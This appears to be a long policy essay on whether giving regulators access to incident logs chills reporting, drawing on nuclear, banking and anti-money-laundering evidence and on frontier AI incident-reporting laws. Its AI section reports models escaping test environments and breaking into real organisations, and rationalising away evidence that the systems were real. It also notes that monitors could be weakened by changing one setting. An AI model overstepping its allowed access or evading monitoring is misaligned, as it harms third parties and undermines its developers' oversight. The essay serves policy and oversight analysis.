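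That last step gives them a rough measure of the capture rate. If an inspector notices 20 defects on her tours and finds 18 of them in the log, staff have recorded 90% of the problems that an outsider can see. They may have recorded a much smaller share of the problems that only an engineer would know about, but an inspector who finds only eight of the 20 knows that staff are leaving many problems out of the log. OSHA's inspectors had no such check when they calculated a rate from the log and left.

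The NRC also treats a short log as a reason to look more closely, as did the Massachusetts board that wrote to hospitals about missing reports. Under NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), an inspection procedure in force since September, staff should record even small problems. If a department reports few of its own problems, inspectors should consider whether staff are setting the bar for reporting too high. It counts against the plant if staff repeatedly fail to record problems they know about.

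Most entries have no regulatory consequence. Inspectors choose seven to nine issues a year to follow up in detail, and a team visits every three years to judge how well the plant finds and fixes its problems. Inspectors do not have to mention their routine screening of the log in an inspection report.

Inspectors also ask workers whether they are afraid to speak up. The procedure suggests questions such as whether a supervisor must approve an entry, whether staff hear what happened to the problems they reported, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for raising a concern. It directs inspectors to interview mostly non-supervisors, from several departments, and to include contractors who have worked at the plant for at least six months.

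### Whom nuclear workers say they fear

Some nuclear workers have feared reporting safety problems even with resident inspectors on site. The three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut shut down in early 1996 because of accumulated safety problems, and one never restarted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a campaign group that monitors nuclear safety, separate investigations by the owner, an independent contractor and the NRC all found that the problems had built up because workers feared management would retaliate if they reported them. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record.

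Nearly two decades of resident inspection had not prevented this. The following year, GAO (1997) warned that NRC inspectors could not physically detect every hazard, so plants depended on employees feeling free to raise concerns.

Later cases are similar. In August 2013 the NRC wrote to the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas about a possible chilling effect, partly because workers had been bringing the agency more allegations since 2010, according to Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant*. It sent a similar letter to the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in March 2016. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight* reports that operators there did not feel they could use every available channel to raise safety concerns without retaliation. The NRC also confirmed allegations of a chilled environment in the operations department at the St. Lucie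 plant in Florida, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*.

The NRC received 56 concerns about chilling in 2023, 39% more than in 2022, according to its review of allegations. Workers most often blamed managers who had asked employees why they wrote a condition report, which is an entry in the plant's problem log, or had told them to discuss concerns with management before writing one or talking to the NRC. Some workers also mentioned pressure to keep to schedule.

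These workers were complaining to the regulator about their managers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the regulator's presence frightens people. It suggests that an inspector can help employees bypass a hostile boss. But the allegations over-represent people who trust the NRC, because an engineer who distrusts the agency is unlikely to tell it so. The rise in 2023 may also mean only that more of the workers who were afraid came forward.

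A better test would compare how many problems staff logged before and after the first resident inspectors arrived, or at plants with more and less intensive inspection. Such counts don't appear to be public. Plants do operate with an inspector reading every entry, but without the counts we can't tell how much more staff would write if the government weren't reading.

Regulator access might also discourage reporting indirectly, through managers. A manager who asks an engineer why she wrote a condition report may be thinking of the inspector who will read it the next morning. The engineer would then say she fears her manager, although the manager was reacting to the inspector. The allegations don't show how often this happens. Managers also have other reasons to dislike condition reports, which can create work, delay a job or embarrass a department even if no inspector sees them.

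## What bank supervision shows about candour with on-site examiners

Government examiners work on site at the largest American banks and can see nearly any internal record they ask for. What they learn is confidential by law, and anyone who leaks it risks a ban from banking or a criminal charge, according to American Banker's *Leaks reignite debate over banks' confidential supervisory information*.

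Supervisors argue that this secrecy makes bankers candid. The claim is hard to test because outsiders can't see what a bank told its examiners. Every American bank also has much the same protection, so researchers have no unprotected banks for comparison. They have instead studied enforcement orders, corrections to banks' accounts, and banks' reports about suspicious customers.

### Why examiners' findings are secret

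Peter Conti-Brown's *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, published by Brookings, explains the legal basis for keeping bank examinations confidential. Congress has made it a crime for examiners to disclose what they learn, and freedom of information law exempts examination records. The Federal Reserve also claims the information as government property, so by that theory a bank that publishes its own examination report is stealing from the government.

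Courts have accepted that supervision needs frank conversation. One wrote that supervision "depends vitally upon the quality of communication" between the bank and the agency. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned in an August 2026 proposal that poorly controlled disclosure could cause bank runs and make banks "apprehensive about openly sharing information" (OCC, 2026). It thought examiners would become less frank too, because public criticism could bring down the bank they were trying to fix. Like Prescott's model, this argument is against publication and assumes that examiners read the bank's records.

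Historians and reformers reply that secrecy hides bad supervision. Conti-Brown wrote that agencies had refused to release some records more than a century old and had deliberately destroyed others. He added that examiners sometimes find that a bank is cheating its customers, and the customers never hear about it.

Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, three lawyers who usually disagree about bank policy, make the same case in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*. Some critics think supervisors are too close to the banks, and others think supervisors use their power to pursue political goals, but neither group can show that it is right while the records stay closed. The three lawyers accept that banks need confidentiality for things like trade secrets, but say agencies regularly use it to protect their own staff.

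They also doubt that the threat of theft charges has much legal force. The OCC first cited the theft law in 1974, without explaining why it applied. In a later case, an employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took copies of banks' plans for their own closure. The judge found that the agency had lost nothing except the thumb drives holding the copies. Prosecutors moved to drop the case after the Supreme Court in 2020 took a narrow view of government property. Other laws still cover examiners who leak.

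Some of this dispute is about timing. Conti-Brown's proposals include releasing everything after a delay, preferably of years rather than decades. A banker who fears that depositors will panic next month has little reason to worry about what a historian will read in ten years, so a delay should preserve most of the candour that secrecy protects.

### What happened when enforcement orders became public

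In 1985 the FDIC proposed to publish its enforcement orders, which require a bank to correct serious problems such as a shortage of capital. Banks warned that this could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the idea. The plan stalled, but Congress required publication in August 1989, during a crisis among savings banks.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, compared orders from before and after the law. They asked the FDIC and the National Archives for the older, secret orders but could not get them. They identified some from public termination notices, which named the bank and gave the original date of secret orders that ended after the law took effect.

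Deposits at banks under public orders fell by between 3.2% and 7% relative to deposits at banks under secret orders. A weak bank therefore has reason to fear publication, as Prescott assumed.

The study didn't measure whether banks told examiners less as a result, but two of its findings are relevant. First, regulators relied more on public figures after the law. Before it, a bank at the 75th percentile for its share of bad loans was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th. Afterwards, it was 1.81 times as likely. Kleymenova and Tomy favour the explanation that regulators expected to have to defend their orders in public, but examiners could also have relied more on published figures because banks were telling them less.

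Second, orders became better at predicting which banks would fail. This would be surprising if examiners had lost much information, although a public order could itself hasten a failure by frightening depositors.

Reformers can also point out that regulators were about five times as likely to issue an order once orders were public. That may be an overestimate, because the method misses any secret order that both began and ended before August 1989, though going back only four years limited the problem.

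### Whether banks' accounts are accurate without a check

American banks publish a financial statement, the call report, every quarter. *Financial statements and reality* examined banks' later revisions to these reports. Banks with new or emerging difficulties had often understated them significantly, intentionally or not, and examinations played a large part in uncovering the problems. Confidential supervision had clearly not been enough to make these banks' figures accurate. But the revisions are weak evidence about candour with examiners, because a bank could hide a loss from depositors in its call report and still admit it to an examiner in private.

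In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) asked whether banks correct more errors under stricter supervisors. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and each gives the bank a confidential rating. The researchers classed a state as lenient if its supervisors regularly rated banks more generously than federal supervisors rated the same banks. They applied this measure to commercial banks from 2001 to 2010 and counted how often banks had to correct errors that had inflated their capital.

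Banks with stricter state supervisors were significantly more likely to correct their accounts, and reported lower income when they did. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the effect became statistically significant in 2007, when the housing crisis was just becoming visible. It weakened after 2008, probably because lenient supervisors had become stricter by then.

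The study shows that strict supervisors found errors that lenient ones missed or tolerated, and that the banks' accounts ended up more accurate. More corrections do not necessarily mean more honest bankers, because if strict supervision made banks report accurately the first time, there would be fewer errors to correct.

Supervisors usually pay most attention to banks they already suspect, so it is hard to tell what an inspection changes. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, largely avoided this problem by using Italian inspections that were unexpected and close to random. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, admitting that the borrower was not repaying properly. The researchers concluded that banks tend to hide loan losses and keep lending to failing firms unless somebody checks.

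*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2017) found that some American banks did more earnings management, using accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier, after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its remote monitoring of them. Their market value relative to the book value of their equity also fell by 7%, so shareholders seem to have valued the monitoring.

Brazil's central bank uses software to help it supervise banks. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) reports that banks revealed inconsistencies in their reported credit risk after the software led supervisors to act.

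These studies all find that closer supervision makes banks' figures more accurate. Examiners' access therefore probably didn't make bankers conceal more than examiners could uncover, since that would have made the accounts less accurate. But a loan's repayment record is hard information, which an examiner can verify. The studies don't measure whether a risk manager writes a memo more or less frankly when she knows an examiner may read it, and an incident log depends much more on that kind of soft information.

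### Italian banks' reports of suspicious transactions

Banks must also report customers they suspect of laundering money, and these reports can be counted and graded. In Italy, banks send these reports to a financial intelligence unit, which analyses them and passes likely cases to law enforcement. Inspectors from this unit and from the central bank visit banks and look for transactions that the banks should have reported.

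Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them. These banks averaged 22 reports a quarter before a visit and 40 afterwards. Most of that increase can't be attributed to the inspection, partly because the banks in the "after" figures were larger. The researchers therefore matched inspected banks with uninspected ones similar in size, location, past reporting and an earlier measure of compliance, and compared how reporting changed in each group.

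| Type of report | Extra reports per bank each quarter after an inspection | Increase relative to the average bank |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 3.6 | 18% |
| Low risk, in the intelligence unit's view | 1.6 | 16% |
| High risk, in the intelligence unit's view | 1.7 | 17% |
| Low risk, in the bank's own view | 0.5 | 7% |
| High risk, in the bank's own view | 2.2 | 17% |

The average is a poor guide to a typical bank. Half of the quarterly counts were two reports or fewer, while one large bank filed 3,900 in a single quarter.

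Action by inspectors after a visit seems to have mattered more than the visit itself. They acted after 192 of the visits, with measures ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. After those visits, banks filed about four more reports a quarter than after visits with no consequences. A visit without action added about one report a quarter, which could easily be chance. A bank that inspectors had not criticised had little reason to change. Inspectors presumably also acted against the banks with the most room for improvement, which would make the action look more effective than it was.

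This fits the view that people respond more to the consequences of a report than to who reads it, although here the penalty was for failing to report. Italian law allows fines and criminal charges for a missed report. The fines vary with the seriousness of the breach and with whether the bank, its managers or an employee was responsible. The researchers had too little data to analyse each type of enforcement action separately, so their results can't show whether making managers personally liable works better than fining the bank.

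The inspections were not random, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain some of the result. The researchers also worked for the central bank and the intelligence unit, the two bodies whose inspections they were evaluating. That gave them access to data outsiders rarely see, and a reason to hope that inspections worked. A later version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), also looked at what investigators did with the reports, and again found that the increase included useful ones.

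The main limit of the Italian results is that they concern suspicious-transaction reports, in which a bank clerk accuses a customer and admits no mistake of her own. Her bank may also be punished if she doesn't file. An engineer reporting her own error has much more to lose, so the results are weak evidence about whether inspections would make her more forthcoming.

### When people report too much

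Penalties for failing to report can also produce too many reports. Gara and colleagues describe a model by the economist Takáts, who argued that very high fines lead banks to report so many harmless transactions that the reports lose their value. He called this "crying wolf".

The incentive is easy to see with a simplified version. A bank that wants to minimise its costs will report a transaction if

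chance that it is laundering × expected fine for missing it > cost of reporting it

Suppose a report costs a bank $100 to prepare, and the expected fine for missing a real case is $10,000. The bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. If the expected fine rises to $1 million, it reports any transaction with more than a 0.01% chance, which may include transactions by a large share of its ordinary customers.

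Suppose the authorities can investigate 1,000 reports a year. At first, banks file 1,000 reports, of which 100 describe real laundering, and investigators find all 100. After the fine rises, banks file 10,000 reports, of which 110 describe real laundering. If investigators can't tell which reports are promising, they will find only about 11 cases, even though banks have reported more crimes than before. Good sorting reduces this loss, and the Italian unit uses both an algorithm and analysts to rate reports.

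Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report, so that they bear some of the cost of uninformative reports. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would raise the cost of a report to $10,000 and restore the 1% threshold. But a fee would suit an incident log poorly, because most employees already gain too little from reporting.

A similar model by Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro includes a more practical remedy, a supervisor who can judge how much effort a bank puts into its reporting. The best level of fines is then lower. An inspector who can see how a bank makes its decisions can penalise carelessness and forgive a reasonable judgement that turns out to be wrong, so the bank has less need to report everything. On this argument, access to internal records could make reports more useful by reducing defensive reporting.

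The evidence on over-reporting is mixed. Gara and colleagues cite Unger and van Waarden's comparison of the Netherlands and the United States after both countries gave banks more discretion over what to report. In the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks, reports became more informative. In the United States, where they relied on harsh sanctions, banks filed more reports, but the reports were no more informative. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much about sanctions.

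High-risk and low-risk reports rose by about the same proportion after the Italian inspections, so the inspections did not produce a flood of trivial reports. Less reassuringly, banks labelled a larger share of their reports as high risk after an inspection, but the intelligence unit's ratings showed no significant change. Banks may have become more worried about these customers, or they may have exaggerated the risk to look diligent. The researchers couldn't tell which.

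Defensive reporting also lacks candour. An engineer who logs 50 trivial faults so that nobody can accuse her of hiding one protects herself without telling the reader which fault worries her. If she describes each one in wording a lawyer would approve, the log will be nearly useless even though it is complete.

Penalties for not reporting also complicate a test for chilling. Staff who are afraid to report should stop reporting minor events first, so a rise in minor reports usually suggests that they are not being deterred. But people who fear a penalty for silence will also file more minor reports. Massachusetts hospitals more than tripled their reports of non-fatal incidents after the state's compliance letter, and some of that increase may have been self-protection. A regulator could check this by reading a sample of the new reports and seeing how many led anyone to fix something.

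### American secrecy rules in 2026

American banks currently need permission for most disclosures of confidential supervisory information. Two agencies proposed loosening these rules in 2026, the FDIC in June and the OCC in August. The OCC took comments until 5 October. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) compares the two proposals.

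| Who could receive information without case-by-case approval | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the same group | Yes | Yes |
| Service providers | Yes, if incorporated in the United States and under a confidentiality agreement | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Possible merger partners | At most two per transaction | At most three in five years, with no limit once a deal is signed |
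| Trade associations | Yes, for anonymised totals or advocacy | Not listed |
| Anyone, after 25 years | Yes, through freedom of information requests | Yes, if the bank chooses to disclose |

Neither plan would let depositors or journalists read a recent examination. The new readers would mostly be businesses that have promised confidentiality, so either plan should reduce candour much less than publication would. A possible merger partner is a partial exception, since a weak bank could lose a buyer because of what it told its examiner.

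The OCC also wants to remove the reference to criminal penalties from its rules. It says the threat has had a "chilling effect" on banks, which hesitate even to ask whether they may share information. The agency could still refer a leak to prosecutors, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

Under the proposal, a business plan that a bank wrote for its own purposes would be confidential supervisory information in the OCC's files but not in the bank's. An incident log would presumably be treated the same way. The rules would keep the examiner's copy from litigants, but litigants could still seek the bank's copy, as patients in Florida did with hospitals. Simpson Thacher thought the boundary would remain unclear for internal documents that discuss regulatory problems, as many log entries would.

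Confidentiality also depends on computer security. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, for example by reviewing it at the bank (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if a breach exposed supervisory information, unless the law prevented it. Banks must report their own serious breaches within 36 hours. Pape (2026) pointed out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that the banks' deadline is binding but nobody can enforce the regulators' promise.

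According to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026), the two agencies also finalised standards in August that focus examiners on material financial risks and limit reviews of past activity. If examiners are unlikely to pursue a minor lapse, a banker may worry less about recording it, but may also take less care to do so.

These changes could make it possible to test whether secrecy makes banks more candid. If the OCC and FDIC loosen their rules and the Federal Reserve does not, researchers could compare how often examiners at each agency find problems that a bank had not mentioned. The comparison would be imperfect, because the OCC and FDIC have also narrowed what their examiners look for. The agencies would probably have to do the research themselves, because outsiders still could not see the necessary records.

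The 25-year rule would help historians sooner. They could ask the OCC for surviving examination records from before and after the 1989 law and see whether banks told examiners less once enforcement orders became public.

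## What frontier AI developers must report, and what followed their disclosures in 2026

Laws on frontier AI developers give regulators much less access than bank examiners have. The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents. The EU has also given its regulator power to demand documents and question staff.

In 2026 several developers disclosed incidents that these laws may not have required them to report. The European Commission responded with questions, and by December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations.

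### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists these as evaluating models, assessing and reducing risks, protecting models against cyberattack, and tracking and reporting serious incidents. The Act requires only that companies report incidents without undue delay, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines that depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

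California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its reporting rules cover harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The rules also cover theft of a model that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

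An incident report to California can be very short. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It borrows some of California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

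| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
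| Protection for employees who report a breach | Yes | Yes | None in the final act |

These thresholds are high. European airlines must report many events that could have endangered an aircraft, whereas California's law mostly requires reports only after someone has been hurt. A regulator who relies on these reports will therefore see very few of a developer's near misses.

### Who may read a report, and how they may use it

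Californians can't obtain incident reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services can share the reports with legislators and the governor, with trade secrets removed, and from 2027 it will publish anonymised totals. Because so few companies train frontier models, readers may be able to guess which one a total describes. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to keep what they learn confidential.

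None of the three laws appears to stop an authority from using a report against the developer that filed it. A developer that reports in time avoids the penalty for not reporting, but doesn't gain the immunity that a Danish pilot gets for doing the same.

Employees have some protection when they report their employer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's duties are legally binding, so the state's whistleblower protections cover people who reveal a breach. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for tech workers, according to Fortune (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection and third-party audits from the final act.

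Whistleblower laws are designed to protect an engineer who exposes her company's wrongdoing, but they do little for one who connects a test machine to the internet by mistake and records it in the company's log. None of these laws includes anything like aviation's just culture, which protects people who report honest mistakes, so her employer decides whether to punish her.

The AI Office's other powers come closer to regulator access. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand information from a developer and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. Fortune adds that the Commission may interview company staff during investigations. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request or giving a misleading answer. These powers took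 effect on 2 August 2026. They let officials ask for particular records when they have a reason to, but give them much less access than an embedded inspector who reads every log entry would have.

### What developers disclosed between July and September

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
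| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations' systems during tests |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm that they are in talks with both companies |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports a further incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model |
| 26 August | News breaks that the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies |
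| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| 14 October | The Commission reveals requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open within weeks |

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

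OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that on 23 July staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and that they found the three incidents the next day. In each, the company had told the model it had no internet access, but an error in the test set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

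The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. A frightened company might therefore have kept the incidents to itself, and California's law probably didn't require a report, since Anthropic described no deaths or injuries. Anthropic's disclosure counts against the idea that developers disclose only what they must. But silence would have been risky, because the company that built the tests was bound to find out, the models had left traces on other people's systems, and reporters were already asking about AI break-ins after OpenAI's announcement.

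The incidents also came from a different kind of record than a hospital's log, which holds what nurses choose to write. An AI developer's computers save a transcript of what a model did in a test, even if nobody admits a mistake. Somebody still has to read the transcript to notice an incident, and the earliest of Anthropic's first three had gone unnoticed since April.

The fourth incident dated from January. Anthropic's July search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was due to investigate the incidents. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This small example fits the second view of regulator access, that records stay incomplete until an outsider is going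 to check them.

METR's arrival can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had started its first search without an outsider asking for one. The case also shows a weakness in deadlines that run from discovery, such as California's 15-day rule, because a developer that never reads its transcripts won't discover the incidents it would have to report.

### How the first account changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. It said the models had mistaken the real systems they attacked for part of a simulation.

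By September, after closer analysis, Anthropic had changed its mind. It concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which had kept going despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

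The July account was more favourable to Anthropic's models than the September one. The company publicly corrected itself within six weeks, so it is unlikely that it was trying to hide the problem, though a sceptic could see the difference between the accounts as a lack of candour.

Anthropic's correction is also relevant to reporting deadlines. The company published its first account six days after finding the incidents, and an important part of it was wrong. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have allowed half that time. European aviation law addresses this by requiring a quick notice first and an analysis months later, and the EU's code of practice for AI likewise provides for an initial report followed by updates. If a regulator treats every later correction as evidence that the first report was misleading, companies will have a reason to say as little as possible at the start.

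### The Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before they told the public, according to an official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The EU was already in talks with both companies by 31 July, when Foo reported on the talks for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

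The Commission's first formal step, a round of information requests, went far beyond the two companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

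The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the incidents. It had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

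*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. Officials wanted to know more about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines under the act can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

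It isn't clear that the act applies to the incidents. Legal experts doubted it in October because the act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. But Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the exemption covers tests, a developer's lawyers could advise it to say nothing about the next incident, because the act would not require a report and the last two companies to volunteer one ended up under scrutiny. If the act does cover tests, staying silent would be much riskier, because the developer could be fined for the incident and again for hiding it.

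### Will investigations discourage the next disclosure?

Few of the people involved have publicly addressed whether enforcement might discourage voluntary disclosure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have warned that an investigation would make it less forthcoming. Virkkunen has said the Commission is ready to take "all necessary steps" to enforce the rules, but doesn't seem to have discussed how this might affect disclosure.

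METR's preliminary note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* acknowledges that disclosure rules could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks, according to an automated summary by PulseAugur. The note also suggests that companies could share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Most American factories kept auditing themselves despite a similar worry, but regulators had seldom used those audits in enforcement. The Commission, by contrast, may be about to use developers' disclosures that way.

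Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $40 billion, which makes the largest possible fine $1.2 billion. If disclosing an incident raises the chance of that fine by five percentage points, disclosure costs the company $60 million on average. If an undisclosed incident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway, the extra penalty for hiding it must exceed $300 million for disclosure to be cheaper. The AI Act allows fines of that size, so the Commission could in principle keep disclosure worthwhile by fining concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. It has not yet fined either company, so developers have no past fines from which to judge whether it would.

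The events of 2026 can't show whether investigation discourages disclosure. Anthropic revealed its fourth incident in September, after the Commission had begun asking questions, so the regulator's early attention did not stop it from disclosing. But METR was about to receive the transcripts, so Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident quiet. All the disclosures also came before the October requests and the report of formal investigations, the events most likely to deter a company.

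Few disclosures in 2027 would be just as hard to interpret. Developers have since tightened their test environments, so fewer incidents may occur. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for instance, describes new monitors that stop a model when it tries to leave a test. To find out whether security has improved or developers have become more secretive, researchers could ask affected organisations to record break-ins that they trace to AI models, then check how many the developer had already reported.

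### METR's access to Anthropic's internal data

While the Commission was asking for documents, METR was working inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This project was separate from METR's investigation of the incidents.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or three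 times.

The public saw METR's conclusion but little of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

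METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also wrote there that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the two versions don't contradict each other, but it was franker about its doubts in the private one.

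That difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic told METR things in confidence that it did not publish, as bank supervisors would expect. METR's access also benefited the public, because outsiders learned that Anthropic's August statement had left out an important doubt.

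METR, however, is much less threatening than a regulator. It can't fine Anthropic or order it to stop training a model, and it had access only because the company agreed. Anthropic also gave competition, rather than blame, as its reason for the redactions. A regulator could address concerns about competition by keeping the evidence confidential, but people who had made mistakes might still fear it.

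The assessment provides even less evidence about candour among employees. METR asked how fast research was moving, which an engineer can answer without admitting to an error. Its investigation of the break-ins is more relevant, because staff may have to explain why nobody checked the internet connection. Anthropic has said that employees may share confidential information with METR for that investigation, which initially runs for eight weeks. According to its website, METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Nothing suggests that it passes on what companies tell it, but an engineer who knows of the connection may want METR to confirm that it doesn't before she answers.

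## What the evidence implies for inspectors reading an AI developer's log

No AI law passed so far gives inspectors standing access to a developer's whole incident log, so the evidence on how staff would react has to come from hospitals, aviation, factories, banks and nuclear plants. AI developers differ from all of these in ways that change what an engineer risks by reporting an incident and what she could hide by not reporting it.

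### How far the older cases carry over

An AI developer's computers keep transcripts of what its models do, so staying silent about an incident is riskier at an AI developer than in a hospital. Dutch air traffic controllers were likewise more willing to report incidents that a machine had recorded.

But people or software must still pick out the incidents from millions of transcripts, and software misses many. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. That study covered commercial cloud services, so the share may differ for models that misbehave in tests. METR found a more relevant weakness when it tested some of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. Changing one setting made the monitors much less likely to check what the company's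 AI agents were doing, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

Candour therefore matters most where people still use their judgement to classify an event, explain why it happened or decide whether a near miss is worth recording. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no standard way of classifying AI incidents and no widely used system for detecting near misses. An engineer could record a model's attempt to escape as a "test configuration error". The entry would be in the log, but an inspector who sorts by category might never read it.

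There are also very few developers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts three to six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants. With so few companies, embedded inspectors are affordable but anonymity is nearly impossible. NASA can disguise a pilot's report because thousands of pilots have similar experiences. If a report describes a new model attacking a company during a test, people in the industry will probably guess which developer it came from, and colleagues will probably guess which team.

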